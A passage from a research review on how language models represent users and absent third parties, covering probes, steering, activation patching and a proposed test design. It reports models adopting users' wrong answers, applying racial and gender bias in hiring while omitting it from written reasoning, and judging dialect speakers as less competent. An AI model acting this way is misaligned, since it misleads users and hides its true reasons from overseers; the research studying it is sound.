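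These results show that Gemma used something it inferred from the name, but it's less clear that this was race in general. The search looked for directions that change decisions, so it would pick up anything about a name that affects this decision. The set was also large, with 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions. Directions found for admissions did reduce bias in hiring, but they failed when the same profile was written as a bulleted list. In that format, averaging made Gemma reject almost everybody.

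When told the applicant's race outright, Gemma admitted only 19% of White applicants and between 57% and 71% of the others, the opposite of its preference when it had only names. Averaging the race directions reduced this bias, but averaging the entire activation worked about as well. A model may therefore treat "Ana is Latina" quite differently from a surname that suggests it. Similarly, probes for user attributes that were trained on explicit statements failed on natural conversations.

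### Setting race and gender to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, worked with larger models and a simpler representation, with one direction for race and one for gender at each layer. To find the direction for race, they averaged the activations for texts about White people and for texts about Black people and took the difference. They divided each number in it by how much that number normally varies, then scaled the result to length 1, which gave a vector *u*. The midpoint between the two groups along this direction is

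*b* = ½ (*r*₁·*u* + *r*₂·*u*),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two averages. The intervention then changes every activation *v* to

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*) *u*.

For example, if the averages for the two groups are 3 and 1 along *u*, the intervention sets every activation to 2 along *u* and leaves all other directions unchanged. The researchers did this for race and gender at every token and layer. Setting the value to zero had damaged some models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

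The researchers tested the method on real résumés with changed names. All prompts told the models not to discriminate, and with short, simple prompts this was enough to keep racial bias in the open models below 2%. When the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, gaps of up to 12% appeared in interview rates. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2% to 11%. Any bias that emerged favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Neutralising the two directions in the four open models reduced the gaps to under 1% in most cases and below 2.5% in all. It also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

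The directions also worked when the résumé had no name. In one test, the researchers added membership of an alumni network, either from a historically Black university (Howard or Morehouse) or from Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, and the intervention shrank the gap, even though the directions came from a separate set of texts. A university can also suggest prestige or region, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge, but race probably accounts for much of the gap, since a direction for race reduced it.

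None of this was visible in the models' explanations. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and it never mentioned race or gender in its written reasoning. The reasoning given for advice about Ana might likewise not show that her background had influenced the advice.

The two hiring studies disagree on how well a representation of race transfers to new prompts. Model size may explain part of this, since Karvonen and Marks used models with 12 to 27 billion parameters and Nguyen and Tan used models with 2 and 3 billion. Karvonen and Marks also changed a single direction per layer throughout the text, while Nguyen and Tan changed hundreds of directions at a single token, where a new prompt format could easily disrupt them. Gemma 2B favored White names and the larger models favored Black ones, so we can't tell whether a model will help or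 harm someone just from knowing that it encodes their race.

Neither study tests binding, because each prompt describes only one applicant. If a prompt described two applicants, Ana and Bea, Karvonen and Marks's intervention would neutralise race and gender for both at once, so its success wouldn't show that the model had linked each woman to her own background. The experiments on traits did show this kind of link between names and attributes.

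### Patients in clinical notes

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, looked for the activations that encode a patient's gender and race. They found gender mostly in the MLPs of the middle layers, where patching could reliably change it. This altered the patient descriptions a model wrote for certain conditions and influenced predictions that correlate with gender, such as the patient's risk of depression. Race was more spread out across the model, and patching could change it only to a degree.

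So a patient's gender is another attribute that a model both encodes and uses. Its effect on predictions of depression shows why it would be hard to decide which uses are wrong. Depression rates differ between women and men, so a prediction that takes gender into account may be more accurate on average but wrong about a particular patient.

### Impressions of a prompt's author

Warmth and competence can also describe a single person. *Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) tests whether three open models with up to 8 billion parameters encode an impression of whoever wrote a prompt. Each model first generated 274,830 messages from imaginary users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". Deas and McKeown then trained linear probes to tell from the model's activations whether a message's writer was supposed to be warm or cold, and competent or incompetent.

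The best probes reached F1 scores between 75 and 90 for warmth and between 75 and 85 for competence. (F1 combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its identified cases that are correct, and its maximum here is 100.) At most layers of every model, the probes beat classifiers that Deas and McKeown trained only on how often each word appeared in a message. These word-count classifiers scored nearly 20% higher for warmth than for competence, probably because cold messages use different words while incompetent ones differ more in style. The competence probes are therefore the more interesting result, because their success is harder to attribute to word choice. A similar check weakened the evidence from TalkTuner's probes.

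Asking the models for their impressions worked much less well. When the supposed author asked "What is your impression of me?", Llama 3.1 8B chose "warm" 96% of the time, and its accuracy was close to chance. When the question was about "the author of the following text", it was right about warmth 81% of the time.

The probes' readings also depended on dialect. For the same texts written in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, the probes rated writers of the African American Language versions as much less competent and slightly less warm. On real user messages, lower competence readings were correlated with more hedging in the models' replies, and lower readings of either competence or warmth were correlated with replies that another model rated as worse. The researchers didn't change the models' impressions of users to test whether the replies would change.

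A model reads the prompt author's own words, but it usually learns about a third party, such as the user's sister Ana, from what somebody else writes. If the user writes "my sister txted me agian", the spelling may affect the model's impression of the user but gives no evidence about Ana. If the user pastes in a message from Ana, she becomes the author of part of the prompt, and the model might judge her competence from her dialect. The probes in this study can't show whether it would, because they were trained on whole prompts with one author.

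### Roles from worried parent to World Bank president

In the role-play experiments, the model itself speaks as somebody else. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, chose 75 roles at five levels: individuals, communities, organisations, institutions and nations or similarly powerful actors. Examples range from a worried parent through a hospital administrator to the president of the World Bank. Each model answered 240 questions in every role, with five versions of the instructions, which gave 90,000 answers per model. The researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of these answers to get one vector per role, then computed

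*g* = average of the vectors at levels 4 and 5 − average of the vectors at levels 1 and 2.

This difference is the Granularity Axis. In Qwen3-8B, the average position of the roles along it rose from 0.5 at the first level to 11.1, 17.3, 22.6 and 23.3 at the next four. The axis also lay close to the direction in which the 75 roles differed most, which the researchers computed without using the levels. That direction accounted for 53% of the variation between roles in Qwen3-8B, and less in larger models (46% in Qwen3-32B and 31% in Llama 3.1 70B). Qin and colleagues picked the roles to cover this range, so it's not surprising that scale was the main difference between the roles.

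The order might come from the answers rather than the roles, since a parent and a central banker would use different words. But when the researchers had two models process identical text after each role instruction, the order remained almost the same. In another test, they compared roles while controlling for topic, formality and emotional tone. Scale accounted for 94% of the remaining variation at the role instruction in Qwen and 74% in Llama, but only 4% and 15% once the models were processing identical text. The role's scale was still detectable in the identical text, but it explained little of the remaining variation in the activations.

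On 12 questions that allow a personal answer, steering Llama 3.1 8B by adding the axis moved its replies from 2.00 to 3.17 on a five-point scale from local to systemic, and subtracting the axis moved them to 1.58. On 40 general policy questions, subtracting the axis also made Llama's replies more local, but 42.5% of them broke down. Qwen's replies to the policy questions were already near the systemic end of the scale and hardly changed.

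The axis concerns role-play because the researchers recorded the model's activations while it wrote as an assigned character, such as a central bank governor, not while it read the words "central bank" in a user's complaint about interest rates. Most of the examples, even at the upper levels, are individuals with varying amounts of power. The president of the World Bank speaks for a large institution but is still one person, so the axis may order characters by the scope of their decisions rather than by the size of a group.

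The inkblot experiment gives another reason to keep roles separate from groups. When GPT-4o mini answered in character as Republicans and Democrats, the classifier couldn't tell the two sets of answers apart. When the model instead predicted how each group would answer, the classifier was right 90% of the time. If the model used the same representation in the same way for both tasks, these results should have been much closer.

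### Can a model represent what a committee believes?

A group can hold a view that some of its members don't share. Suppose the choir's committee has agreed to collect the piano from storage, but its treasurer has since met the buyer, knows the piano isn't there, and has told nobody. The committee will still send a van to the storage unit. To predict this, a model would have to keep the committee's belief separate from the treasurer's.

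These studies support only the idea that models represent a group as a label with associated traits. None shows a model representing a group as a collective with its own beliefs. The regional ratings attach traits to a label, and the inkblot predictions concern what individual members would see. In the hiring and clinical experiments, group membership is an attribute of one person.

A model might still handle simple cases involving groups with the mechanisms it uses for individuals. The lookbacks that connect Bob with the contents of his bottle rely on order of mention and don't seem to require that "Bob" be one person, so they could perhaps connect "the committee" with "storage" in the same way. It gets harder when the treasurer learns the truth, because the model then has to work out whether the committee has learned it too. That depends not just on what someone saw, as it does for Bob,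 but also on who told whom and whether the treasurer can speak for the rest.

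## Whether the user is represented differently from other people

The model knows about the committee and its treasurer only through the user, who also has beliefs. A model may read "I think the piano is in storage" in one conversation and "Ana thinks the piano is in storage" in another. It could encode both in the same format, as a person linked to a claim, or use a separate format for the user. Even if the format is the same, the model could accept the claim more readily from the user.

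"I think the piano is in storage" is usually a cautious way of saying where the piano is, while "Ana thinks the piano is in storage" is a statement about Ana and often hints that she is wrong. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, which tested 41 open models, found that both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief to John after "John thinks" than after a description of where John looks. A model trained on human writing may therefore treat the user's sentence and the one about Ana differently without having a special representation of the user.

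### Acknowledging a mistaken belief

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a test of whether models can tell belief, knowledge and fact apart. In some questions, the user says she believes something and then asks whether she believes it. The right answer is yes, even if the belief is false. Matched questions replace "I" with a name such as Mary.

The 2024 study covered fifteen models that are now out of date. A journal version from November 2025 extended the test to 24 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek. The press release, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), gives the average drop in accuracy when the stated belief was false instead of true:

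| Models | "I believe that…" | "Mary believes that…" |
|---|---|---|
| Released before GPT-4o (May 2024) | 38.6% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o and later | 34.3% | 1.6% |

The newer models had almost no trouble with Mary's false beliefs but were hardly better than the older ones with the user's. When they failed, they corrected the false claim instead of acknowledging the belief. The researchers suggested that models lack a good mental model of their users (reported in Dolan, 2025, *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*).

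The models may have taken "I believe that" as introducing a claim about the world and responded to the claim, as a person might. Training assistants to correct misinformation would encourage this. KaBLE measures only answers, so a model that corrected the user may still have encoded what she believed. Probes like those Zhu and colleagues trained on stories could check for this on the questions that models got wrong.

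### Adopting a mistaken belief

In KaBLE, models contradict the user when they should only acknowledge what she thinks. Models can also do the opposite and give up a correct answer because the user suggested a wrong one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, studied this in seven open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each. They took multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects and began each with a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", which always named a wrong option. On average, the models chose that option 63.7% of the time.

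The researchers then introduced the person holding the opinion as a beginner, an intermediate or an expert, either in the first person ("As a novice in high-school statistics, I…") or in the third ("A novice in high-school statistics…", followed by what "they" believe). Averaging the published figures for the seven models gives these rates of agreement with the wrong answer:

| Level of expertise | First person | Third person | Difference |
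|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 62.8% | 43.5% | 19.3 points |
| Intermediate | 60.9% | 46.2% | 14.6 points |
| Advanced | 62.3% | 48.1% | 14.2 points |

The paper reports an average difference of 13.6%, which must mean percentage points, although the figures in the table average about 16. All seven models agreed more often with "I" than with "they" at every level of expertise.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models ignore expertise because they don't encode it. The first-person results fit that conclusion, but some models did respond to expertise in the third person. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with third-person beginners 23.9% of the time and third-person experts 35.3% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar rise. In the first person, both models agreed slightly more with beginners. So these two models discounted a beginner's opinion only when the beginner was someone other than the user.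 Falcon 7B, by contrast, agreed less with experts than with beginners in the third person.

Three of the seven models, OPT, Pythia and Falcon, had no training as assistants and still showed the gap. The common explanation for deference, that training on human ratings rewards assistants for agreeing with users, therefore can't fully explain these results. For a model that only continues text, "I" is the document's author, and the answer that comes next is probably by the same author. If models infer an author's beliefs, as Andreas argues, the answer should match the author's stated opinion.

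### Separate clusters for "I" and "they"

To find out where the two wordings diverge inside the model, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, a method that converts the activation at each layer into the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. They then compared the predictions with and without an opinion in the prompt using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σₓ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)),

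which is zero when the distributions *P* and *Q* are identical and grows as they differ. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the divergence stayed close to zero until about layer 24 for both wordings. After that it rose faster and higher for "I".

This adds little to the behavioural result. In the last layers, the logit lens shows something close to the model's final answer, and "I" changed that answer more often than "they" did, so the predictions there were bound to diverge more with "I".

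Wang and colleagues also averaged the activations at layer 32 for each combination of grammatical person and expertise, and compared the averages by cosine similarity (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions). Averages with the same grammatical person were similar regardless of expertise. The averages for first-person and third-person experts had a similarity of -0.04. The researchers take this as evidence that grammatical person changes how the model processes an opinion.

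But any language model would give "I" and "they" different activations, because they are different words in differently built sentences. Another of the paper's comparisons shows that such clusters are weak evidence about how models represent people. Prompts with only "I believe" formed a separate cluster from prompts in which "I" first stated a level of expertise, with similarities between -0.955 and -0.998. The user held the opinion in both cases, and the models agreed with it about equally often. Yet these two wordings of the user's opinion were further apart than the user's opinion and somebody else's.

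Some of that distance may come from the researchers' first step, principal component analysis, which normally subtracts the average of all the activations. If three of four groups overlap, the subtraction places the fourth on the opposite side of zero from the other three, however small the original difference was.

A cluster would be better evidence that the model represents the user if it stayed the same when the wording changed. For example, the user could paste in a message in which Ana writes "I believe the piano is in storage". If the activation fell in the same cluster as the user's own "I" statements, the cluster would be tracking the pronoun rather than the user.

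Wang and colleagues used activation patching, but only between prompts with and without an opinion. Copying activations from the prompts without an opinion into those with one reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36%. They didn't patch between "I" and "they" prompts, so the effect of the two clusters on the answers remains untested. In Llama, they also patched the last layer, where the activation already nearly determines the answer.

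### The user compared with other sources

The third-person speaker in these prompts was a stranger with a stated level of expertise, but users also quote friends, doctors and textbooks. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) used questions that four recent commercial models (Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6) normally answered correctly. They presented the models with the same wrong answer attributed to the user, to a neutral third party or to a credible source such as an expert or a reference work.

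The models adopted the wrong answer more often when it came from the user than when it came from the neutral third party, so newer models still give the user more weight than a neutral third party. They adopted it far more often from a credible source than from the user. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers in the same prompt, models that changed their answer mostly adopted the source's.

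*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) found something similar in 14 open models and about 42,000 factual questions. When X was wrong, "An expert in this area said the answer is X" lowered accuracy by 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than any wording that presented the opinion as the user's alone. The largest drop, 0.29, came from "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" Some models may have been answering that question literally, since it asks for a shared opinion that the user has just stated.

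If models agreed with users in order to please them, they should agree less when the user can't see the answer. Shapira and colleagues tested this by telling the models that only an independent grader would read the reply. The user's false claim still shifted the answers by about as much. The researchers checked separately that the models understood who would see the reply and could act on that knowledge. This suggests that the user's words influence the answer mainly because the model treats them as information.

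### Judging persuasion as the poster or as an observer

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) varied the model's role instead of the source of a claim. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark replies that change their minds. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had persuaded the poster. Eight models judged every reply twice, once while playing the poster and once as an observer predicting the poster's reaction.

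All eight models judged more replies unpersuasive as observers than as posters. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed the most. Its error rates imply that it judged about 80% of replies persuasive when it played the poster and about 20% when it observed, while the true figure was 50%. Its total error rate was similar in both roles (45.6% and 46.8%), so changing roles reversed its bias without making it more accurate. Even as posters, the models agreed with the real posters only slightly more often than chance.

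The researchers suggest that a model playing the poster faces the argument directly and tends to give way, while one playing an observer is not under that pressure. People, by contrast, usually expect others to be more easily influenced than themselves.

In this study, "first person" refers to a role the model plays, and the belief in question is not the user's. So the study can't show that a model represents users differently from third parties. It does suggest that a user who wants to know whether a letter would persuade Ana could get one answer by asking "Would this persuade Ana?" and a different one by asking the model to reply as Ana.

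### Trust in the user's account

A model can't check most of what users say about absent people, so it can only decide how far to rely on it. In *TRUSTMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing a model's activations changes this reliance. They define trust as an assistant's willingness to make itself vulnerable to the user by acting on a claim it can't verify. Following a 1995 theory of trust in organisations, they distinguish three grounds for trust: the user's ability (competence in the matter), benevolence (good intentions towards those affected) and integrity (adherence to principles, which the study tests with conversations where the user's account changes or contains errors).

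Claude Opus 5 wrote 2,000 conversations for the study, each with two possible replies. Both replies do what the user asked, but only one relies on the user's word.

One family of benevolence scenarios involves requests that affect a specific person the assistant knows only from the user's account. The user may want to complain about a neighbour, write to a child's teacher or prepare for a difficult talk with an employee. In one example, the user wants a reference for a young person they mentored at a community garden, who they say handled the seed funding honestly. The trusting reply offers to stress the applicant's integrity in managing the money, while the other offers to mention the applicant's experience in managing it.

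The researchers learned one steering vector *v* for each layer and added it to the activations at every token of the user's last message. During training, a random sign *d* (+1 or -1) determined whether they added or subtracted the vector. The main part of the loss was

−log σ( *d* β [ log(π_*d*(*T*) / π₀(*T*)) − log(π_*d*(*D*) / π₀(*D*)) ] ).

Here *T* is the trusting reply and *D* the distrustful one, π_*d* is the probability of a reply with steering, π₀ is its probability without steering, and β is a constant. The loss falls when adding the vector makes the trusting reply relatively more likely and subtracting it makes the distrustful reply relatively more likely.

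They trained on 1,800 conversations and tested on the other 200, using six models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They had another model compare steered replies with unsteered ones, and its choices matched human judgement in 78.3% of a sample of 60. In all six models, adding the vectors made replies more trusting and subtracting them made replies less so, with stronger steering having a larger effect. Because the researchers changed only the activations on the user's message, the effect must come from how the model processed that message.

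The vectors may not be what an unsteered model uses to decide whom to trust, because training selects any direction that produces the desired replies. Lasnier and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors could also capture related features such as doubt, although the vectors' directions are almost unrelated to the known directions for refusal and sycophancy.

The effect of steering is also ambiguous when a request concerns a third party. The message about the reference letter is mostly about the applicant, so steering its tokens could produce a warmer letter either by raising the model's trust in the user or by improving its impression of the applicant. Testing complaints could show which is happening. If the vector increases trust in the user, a complaint about a neighbour should become harsher, but if it improves the model's impression of everyone in the message, the complaint should become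 milder. The overall results combine references and complaints with many other requests, so they don't show which explanation is right.

### Similar encoding, unequal weight

Work on traits and emotions gives little evidence that models represent the user in a separate format. The slots for the current and previous person depend on position in the text, regardless of who is speaking, and the same emotion vectors apply to the human and the assistant. Neither finding covers what a model infers about a user's age or education.

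Deference to the user doesn't require a special format either. Shapira and colleagues found a small set of weights in open models that supported deference to users, and set those weights to zero. The models then deferred less but kept most of their other abilities. They also became less responsive to other sources, including reliable ones that corrected them, even though the researchers hadn't used such cases to choose the weights. Models therefore seem to rely on some of the same weights to accept claims from users and from other sources.

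The commercial models show a similar link in their behaviour, as the model that adopted fewer of the user's suggestions also adopted far fewer from a credible source. In a test where half the suggested answers were right, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and the credible source's 27% of the time. For Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%.

A model could therefore represent the user's belief about the piano and Ana's in the same format, keep the two separate, and still give the user's belief more influence on its reply. Nobody has yet measured both a belief's format and its influence in the same model. The studies of deference also used factual questions whose answers the model may have learned in training, so it may have information that contradicts a mistaken user. It has no such information about whether Ana was rude on the phone, and often has only the user's account.

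## How to test for a representation of an absent person

The experiments on traits, beliefs and emotions each tested part of what it would take for a model to represent Ana. One experiment on her anger can combine their methods. The researcher needs an open model, so that she can record and change activations, and a few hundred sets of short messages such as this one: "Ana is angry about the piano. Bea is calm. I am calm. I'm ringing Ana tonight and meeting Bea on Friday." The researcher trains a probe to predict Ana's mood from the activation at the second "Ana", which comes after "angry".

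### Change Ana's mood and nothing else

Ana, Bea and the user can each be angry or calm, which gives eight versions of every message. These form four pairs in which only Ana's mood differs. All eight versions of a message have to go into the same set, either training or test, because otherwise the probe could score well by recognising the message.

This step guards against a probe that detects emotion words but not whom they describe. A classifier that counted mood words and chose the majority mood would be right about Ana in six of the eight versions (75%). It would always be wrong in the other two, where Bea and the user both feel the opposite of Ana, so the researcher should report those two separately. If the probe is still right about Ana in them, the activation must contain something about whose anger it is.

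The same messages can be used to test whether the probe is reading the user's mood. If the reading at "Ana" shifts when only the user's mood changes, the probe is partly measuring the user. The probe could confuse Ana's anger with the user's because the two moods often go together in real conversations, where someone whose sister has just shouted at them is likely to be upset. The emotion vectors that Anthropic derived from stories also resembled those for the present speaker, which adds to the risk.

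### Swap names, order and speaker

If Ana always comes first, a probe can succeed by learning the mood of whoever is described first. So the researcher trains it on messages that describe Ana first and tests it on messages that describe Bea first. A probe that has learned position will give Bea's mood as Ana's. The model may well use order of mention to find Ana's mood, as the work on binding suggests, but this doesn't invalidate the test, which only checks whether the mood it finds is Ana's.

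A researcher should also use many names and hold some out for the test, in case the probe has learned something specific to the name "Ana". To change the speaker, she can move the descriptions of Ana from the user's message to the assistant's summary of it, or to a pasted message from Bea. If the probe works only on the user's own words, it depends on who is speaking as well as on Ana.

Another version of the test makes Ana the user, so that she writes "I am angry" herself. If the probe trained on absent people still works, the model probably encodes her anger in a similar format in both roles. If the probe fails, the formats may differ, but the model could still represent Ana well when she is absent.

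### Imply the mood

Next, the researcher replaces the mood words with descriptions of behavior. In the new messages, Ana hung up on the user, while Bea asked what she could bring to lunch. The researcher tests the original probe on these messages without retraining it. High accuracy would suggest that the probe detects anger rather than the word "angry". Other probes have failed at this step, including the emotion classifier that did well on generated dialogues and poorly on natural documents.

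The phrase "hung up" can signal anger just as an emotion word would, so some test messages need to pair it with an innocent explanation, such as "Ana hung up because the doctor had called her in." If a probe still classifies Ana as angry, it is reacting to the phrase rather than to what the message implies about her.

A failure on implied moods is harder to interpret, because the model may not have worked out that Ana was angry. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar problem with altered false-belief stories, such as those that put an object in a transparent bag. Models made many mistakes on these stories, but far fewer when the text spelled out what the physical details implied. The researcher can similarly spell out that Ana hung up to make a point. If the probe works only with this addition, the model had trouble interpreting Ana's behaviour rather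 than linking her mood to her.

### Put unrelated text between the mentions

In a short message, the second "Ana" is only a few words away from "angry", so its activation could contain information from the recent text that has nothing to do with her. The researcher therefore inserts 50, 500 or 5,000 words of neutral text, such as a description of repairing a fence, and measures activations both during this text and at the later "Ana".

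Suppose a message describes Ana as angry, moves on to a fence, and then names her again. If a probe stops detecting the anger during the text about the fence but detects it again at "Ana", the model is retrieving it when her name comes up. If the probe detects it throughout, the model may be keeping a running record. The message should also mention someone new, such as Carla, without describing her. If the probe's output at Carla's name changes with Ana's mood, the probe is measuring the mood of the whole message.

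If the reading at "Ana" fades as the gap grows, the model may still be able to go back to the original description, as in the tests with coloured objects.

### Change Ana's activations

Bogdan and Lindsey found that a model may not use what a probe can decode, so the last step has to be an intervention.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of test on Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe could decode the position of the pieces from the network's activations. When researchers changed the activations to match a board with one piece flipped, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

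For Ana, the researcher runs the version in which she is calm and copies the activations at her words into the version in which she is angry. She does this layer by layer, first at the description of Ana and then at the later mention of her name. In the earliest layers, patching the word "angry" is much the same as editing the message, so the later layers are more informative. After each patch, she asks one of these questions in a fresh run:

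- How does Ana feel?
- How does Bea feel?
- How does the user feel?
- When is the user ringing Ana?
- Should the user ring Ana tonight or wait?

The patch should change the answer about Ana's mood, and may change the advice, but it should not change the answers about Bea, the user or the date. If the answer about Bea's mood also changes, either the model has stored one mood for the whole message or the patch has carried over too much. If nothing changes, the model may not use the information at that position, or it may be getting it from another position, so the researcher should patch both together before ruling out the first.

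She also needs two controls. The first is to copy activations from another message in which Ana is equally angry, which should not change the answers. The second is to patch in both directions, from angry to calm and from calm to angry, to show whether the patch transfers a mood or just pushes the model towards one answer.

### How to read the results

The numbers in this table are invented. The first five rows give the probe's accuracy at the later "Ana", and the others give the share of answers that switched after a patch.

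| Invented test result | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| All eight versions | 95% | 75% (counting mood words) |
| Bea and the user both feel the opposite of Ana | 91% | 0% (counting mood words) |
| The same, with new names, order and speaker | 88% | 0% (counting mood words) |
| The same, with 500 words between mentions | 85% | 0% (counting mood words) |
| Everyone's mood only implied | 66% | 50% (guessing) |
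| Description of Ana patched: answer about Ana | 82% | 3% (patch with the same mood) |
| Description of Ana patched: answer about Bea | 4% | 3% (patch with the same mood) |
| Description of Ana patched: answer about the user | 5% | 3% (patch with the same mood) |
| Description of Ana patched: advice about ringing her | 30% | 3% (patch with the same mood) |
| Later "Ana" patched: answer about Ana | 6% | 3% (patch with the same mood) |

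The 95% is weaker evidence than the 91% below it, because counting words already gets 75%. The next two rows rule out position and nearby text as the main explanation. The 66% is poor, so the results would justify saying that the model represents Ana's anger when the user names it, but not that it reliably does so when the user only says that she hangs up.

The patches at Ana's description change the answers about her and hardly affect those about Bea and the user, so the model binds the mood to Ana and uses it. Patching the later "Ana" barely changes the answers, although the probe worked well there. The probe was apparently reading a copy that the answers don't depend on. A researcher who had patched only that word would have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't use Ana's mood.

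If the answer about Bea had switched 78% of the time, the conclusion would be different. The probe scores would still be high, but the model would be using something closer to the mood of the message.

### Baselines and control tasks

A baseline is a simpler method that lacks whatever the experiment is meant to detect. One baseline counts mood words without tracking whose mood they describe. Another trains a probe on context-free embeddings, the token vectors from before the first layer. If this probe does as well as one trained on later activations, the later probe's accuracy is little evidence of how the model interpreted the message.

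*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows how much this baseline can matter. It re-examines an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who gave a model prompts that contradicted a fact it had learned, for instance by making Rome the capital of France. They measured how strongly the model's layers favoured the true answer and the false one, and sorted the sets of measurements into three groups. They then gave the model examples and had it predict the group for new cases. Success was supposed to show that the model could examine its own beliefs.

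Singh and colleagues trained probes on the context-free embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The probes had no access to the rest of the prompt, so they couldn't even detect that it contained a falsehood. Their accuracy was at least as good as the models':

| What the groups measure | Llama 3-70B: model | Llama 3-70B: probe | Gemma 3-27B: model | Gemma 3-27B: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
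| Strength of the true answer | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Strength of the false answer | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the probes picked up simple properties such as how common a name is. Probes for absent people could easily do the same. "My mother-in-law" probably appears in more angry stories than "my grandmother", so a probe trained on real messages might predict anger from the label alone. In the experiment with Ana and Bea, each name occurs equally often with both moods, so a probe on the name's embedding can't do better than 50%.

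A control task keeps the activations but replaces the labels with random ones. For example, the researcher could label each name "angry" or "calm" by tossing a coin, keep that name's label the same in every message, and train the same kind of probe again. If the probe learns the random labels, it is flexible enough to memorise names, and may have done so in the real task too. The important number is how much better it does with real moods than with random labels.

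Singh and colleagues also used random labels, to test another explanation for a result from Ji-An and colleagues. In the original experiment, models had learned to predict labels that came from a probe on their own activations. The texts described ethical or unethical acts, so the models might have been judging the acts. Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels before training the probe, which then defined a direction in the activations unrelated to ethics. The models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always choosing the more common label.

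### Why the researcher shouldn't just ask the model

A model can answer whether it has represented Ana as angry from the message alone, as any other reader could, so asking it isn't a sufficient test, though it would be much easier. Singh and colleagues therefore require evidence of privileged access, meaning that the answer depends on something in the model's internal state that the input alone doesn't reveal.

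Steering meets that requirement, because the added vector isn't in the text. Anthropic reported that Claude could sometimes detect when researchers injected a concept into its activations. Singh and colleagues tried this on open models and added a condition where they injected nothing, but the prompt told the model it was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often labelled these cases as injections too. Even when the models could also answer "input manipulation", they couldn't reliably tell the prompts from the injections. They seem to have detected something odd but not where it came from.

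Singh and colleagues also argue that introspection in a strong sense requires a representation about another representation. That requirement doesn't apply to Ana's case, which concerns only whether the model represents Ana. Singh and colleagues accept that interventions can show that a representation affects behaviour.

### Predicting Ana and acting on the prediction

In the invented results, a patch changed the answer about Ana's mood 82% of the time but changed the advice only 30% of the time. Good advice depends on more than Ana's mood, so some difference is reasonable. But the model might also describe her correctly and then fail to take her into account when giving advice.

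Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. They argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken" because they can't detect when a model has the first without the second. People who can predict somebody usually act on the prediction, so psychologists can learn a lot from testing the literal kind. Riemer and colleagues say researchers can't assume the same consistency in language models.

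Their simplest test was rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who made the same move 100 times. They measured functional theory of mind by regret,

Δ = Σₜ (*r*\*ₜ − *r*ₜ),

where *r*ₜ is the model's reward in round *t* and *r*\*ₜ is the reward of the best strategy against that opponent. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so random play costs an average of 1 point per round.

Llama-2 70B Chat predicted the opponent's next move correctly 92.1% of the time but lost 0.857 points per round, barely better than random play. Acting on its own predictions would have reduced the loss to 0.119. Mixtral predicted correctly 96.7% of the time and lost 0.542. Llama 3 70B lost 0.238 even when the researchers gave it the opponent's next move, while a simple learning program without that information lost 0.083.

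A model can also respond well to someone without being able to describe them well. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost only 0.074 points per round, although it predicted the opponent's move correctly just 63.7% of the time. A researcher who only asked a model how Ana feels could therefore underestimate the model.

Riemer and colleagues answer several objections. One is that game theory recommends playing rock, paper and scissors equally often. They reply that this protects a player against the worst possible opponent but makes no sense against one who always plays rock. Another is that literal theory of mind is enough when people want only information and will decide for themselves. They grant this for some uses, but point out that people usually benefit from a recommendation as well. An assistant can answer "Is Ana angry?" with a prediction alone, but to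 answer "What should I tell her?" it must also give advice that fits the prediction.

Van Duijn and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the gap. The model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not use it unprompted, or its representations may not be connected to its choice of action. The success of prompts that tell a model to first consider the other person supports the second explanation.

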